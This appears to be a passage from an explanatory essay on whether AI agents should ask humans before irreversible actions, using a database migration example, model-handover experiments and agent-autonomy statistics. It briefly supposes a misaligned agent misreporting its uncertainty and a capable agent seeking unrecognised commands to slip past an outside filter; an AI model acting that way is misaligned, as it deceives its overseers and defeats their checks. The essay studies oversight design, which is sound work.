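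The bound weakens when mistakes are very serious. If a failed migration is as bad as 100,000 handovers, an average error of only 0.1 percentage points in the estimate still permits an extra loss equivalent to 100 handovers. The bound also does not limit how bad a single decision can be.

Shaikh also tested a simplified version on 257 programming tasks with two Qwen models. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. With handovers, the pair solved 74.7%, and the small model handed 37% of tasks to the large one, on average after writing 29% of its answer. Together, they generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model did alone. But this count weights both models' tokens equally, although the large model has almost five times as many parameters, so the pair used more compute than the count suggests.

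The stronger model was a limited advisor because it also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model got wrong. Some failures also looked confident. For part of the stretch between roughly a quarter and halfway through an answer, the model's uncertainty was no higher in failing answers than in successful ones.

For the migration, this method suits writing the script. A half-written script does no harm, so the agent can wait for more evidence before it hands over. Delaying the handover would be dangerous while the script is running, because the next step may be the deletion.

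### Would agents ask, and would anyone answer?

One objection is that a misaligned agent may not ask for help. Plaut agrees that such an agent would probably misreport its uncertainty. He intends the approach as part of training, not as a way to catch a misaligned agent after deployment. Developers would design the agent to be uncertain about its true objective. It would then have a reason to ask, because the answer would help it find out what it should do.

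This is a reasonable aim, but the training might fail, and the theorems do not cover that case. A filter outside the agent is more robust because it holds back the deletion whether or not the agent is inclined to ask. A capable agent trying to avoid the filter could still look for a command it doesn't recognise.

Another objection is that the requests may overwhelm the people who have to answer them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. On the most complex goals, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. This comparison used a sample of 500,000 sessions, according to the figure captions reproduced by MarketNews.

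Deployed agents ask questions fairly often, but mostly not the ones the theorems would require. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* lists the most common reasons for asking as offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information (21%) and clarifying a vague request (13%). None of these is a warning that the next action can't be undone. The figures don't show how many necessary questions the agent failed to ask.

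These users were working with the agent, so they were there to answer its requests. One person who supervises many agents has less time for each. If a careful decision takes 36 seconds, about as long as volunteers took with the better displays in the experiment of Hossain and colleagues, one supervisor can answer 100 requests an hour. At two requests per agent per hour, the supervisor could handle at most 50 agents, and could easily miss dangerous requests among so many.

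Plaut concedes that asking may become impractical at some ratio of agents to supervisors. He replies that, at least where the stakes are high, people should not deploy agents they cannot supervise even partly. This is a position about what companies ought to do, and it doesn't reduce the number of requests. Agents can ask less often by using precedents and reversible steps. In the migration, the agent needs an answer only about the deletion, and it could ask about several unused columns in one request.

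Companies may deploy unsupervised agents anyway, because autonomy is profitable. Plaut cites this commercial pressure as his reason for also studying caution without outside help. Users also give agents autonomy. According to CFA UK's summary of Anthropic's study, new users approve all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to jc-aiwiki.

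Anthropic regards this change as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when necessary. The second approach is sensible for work on files that a programmer can restore. It fails for the deletion of the phone numbers, which may take less than a second, because the user would have to interrupt the agent before there was anything to see. Users can still let the agent run the rest of the migration automatically, as long as the software holds back that one command.
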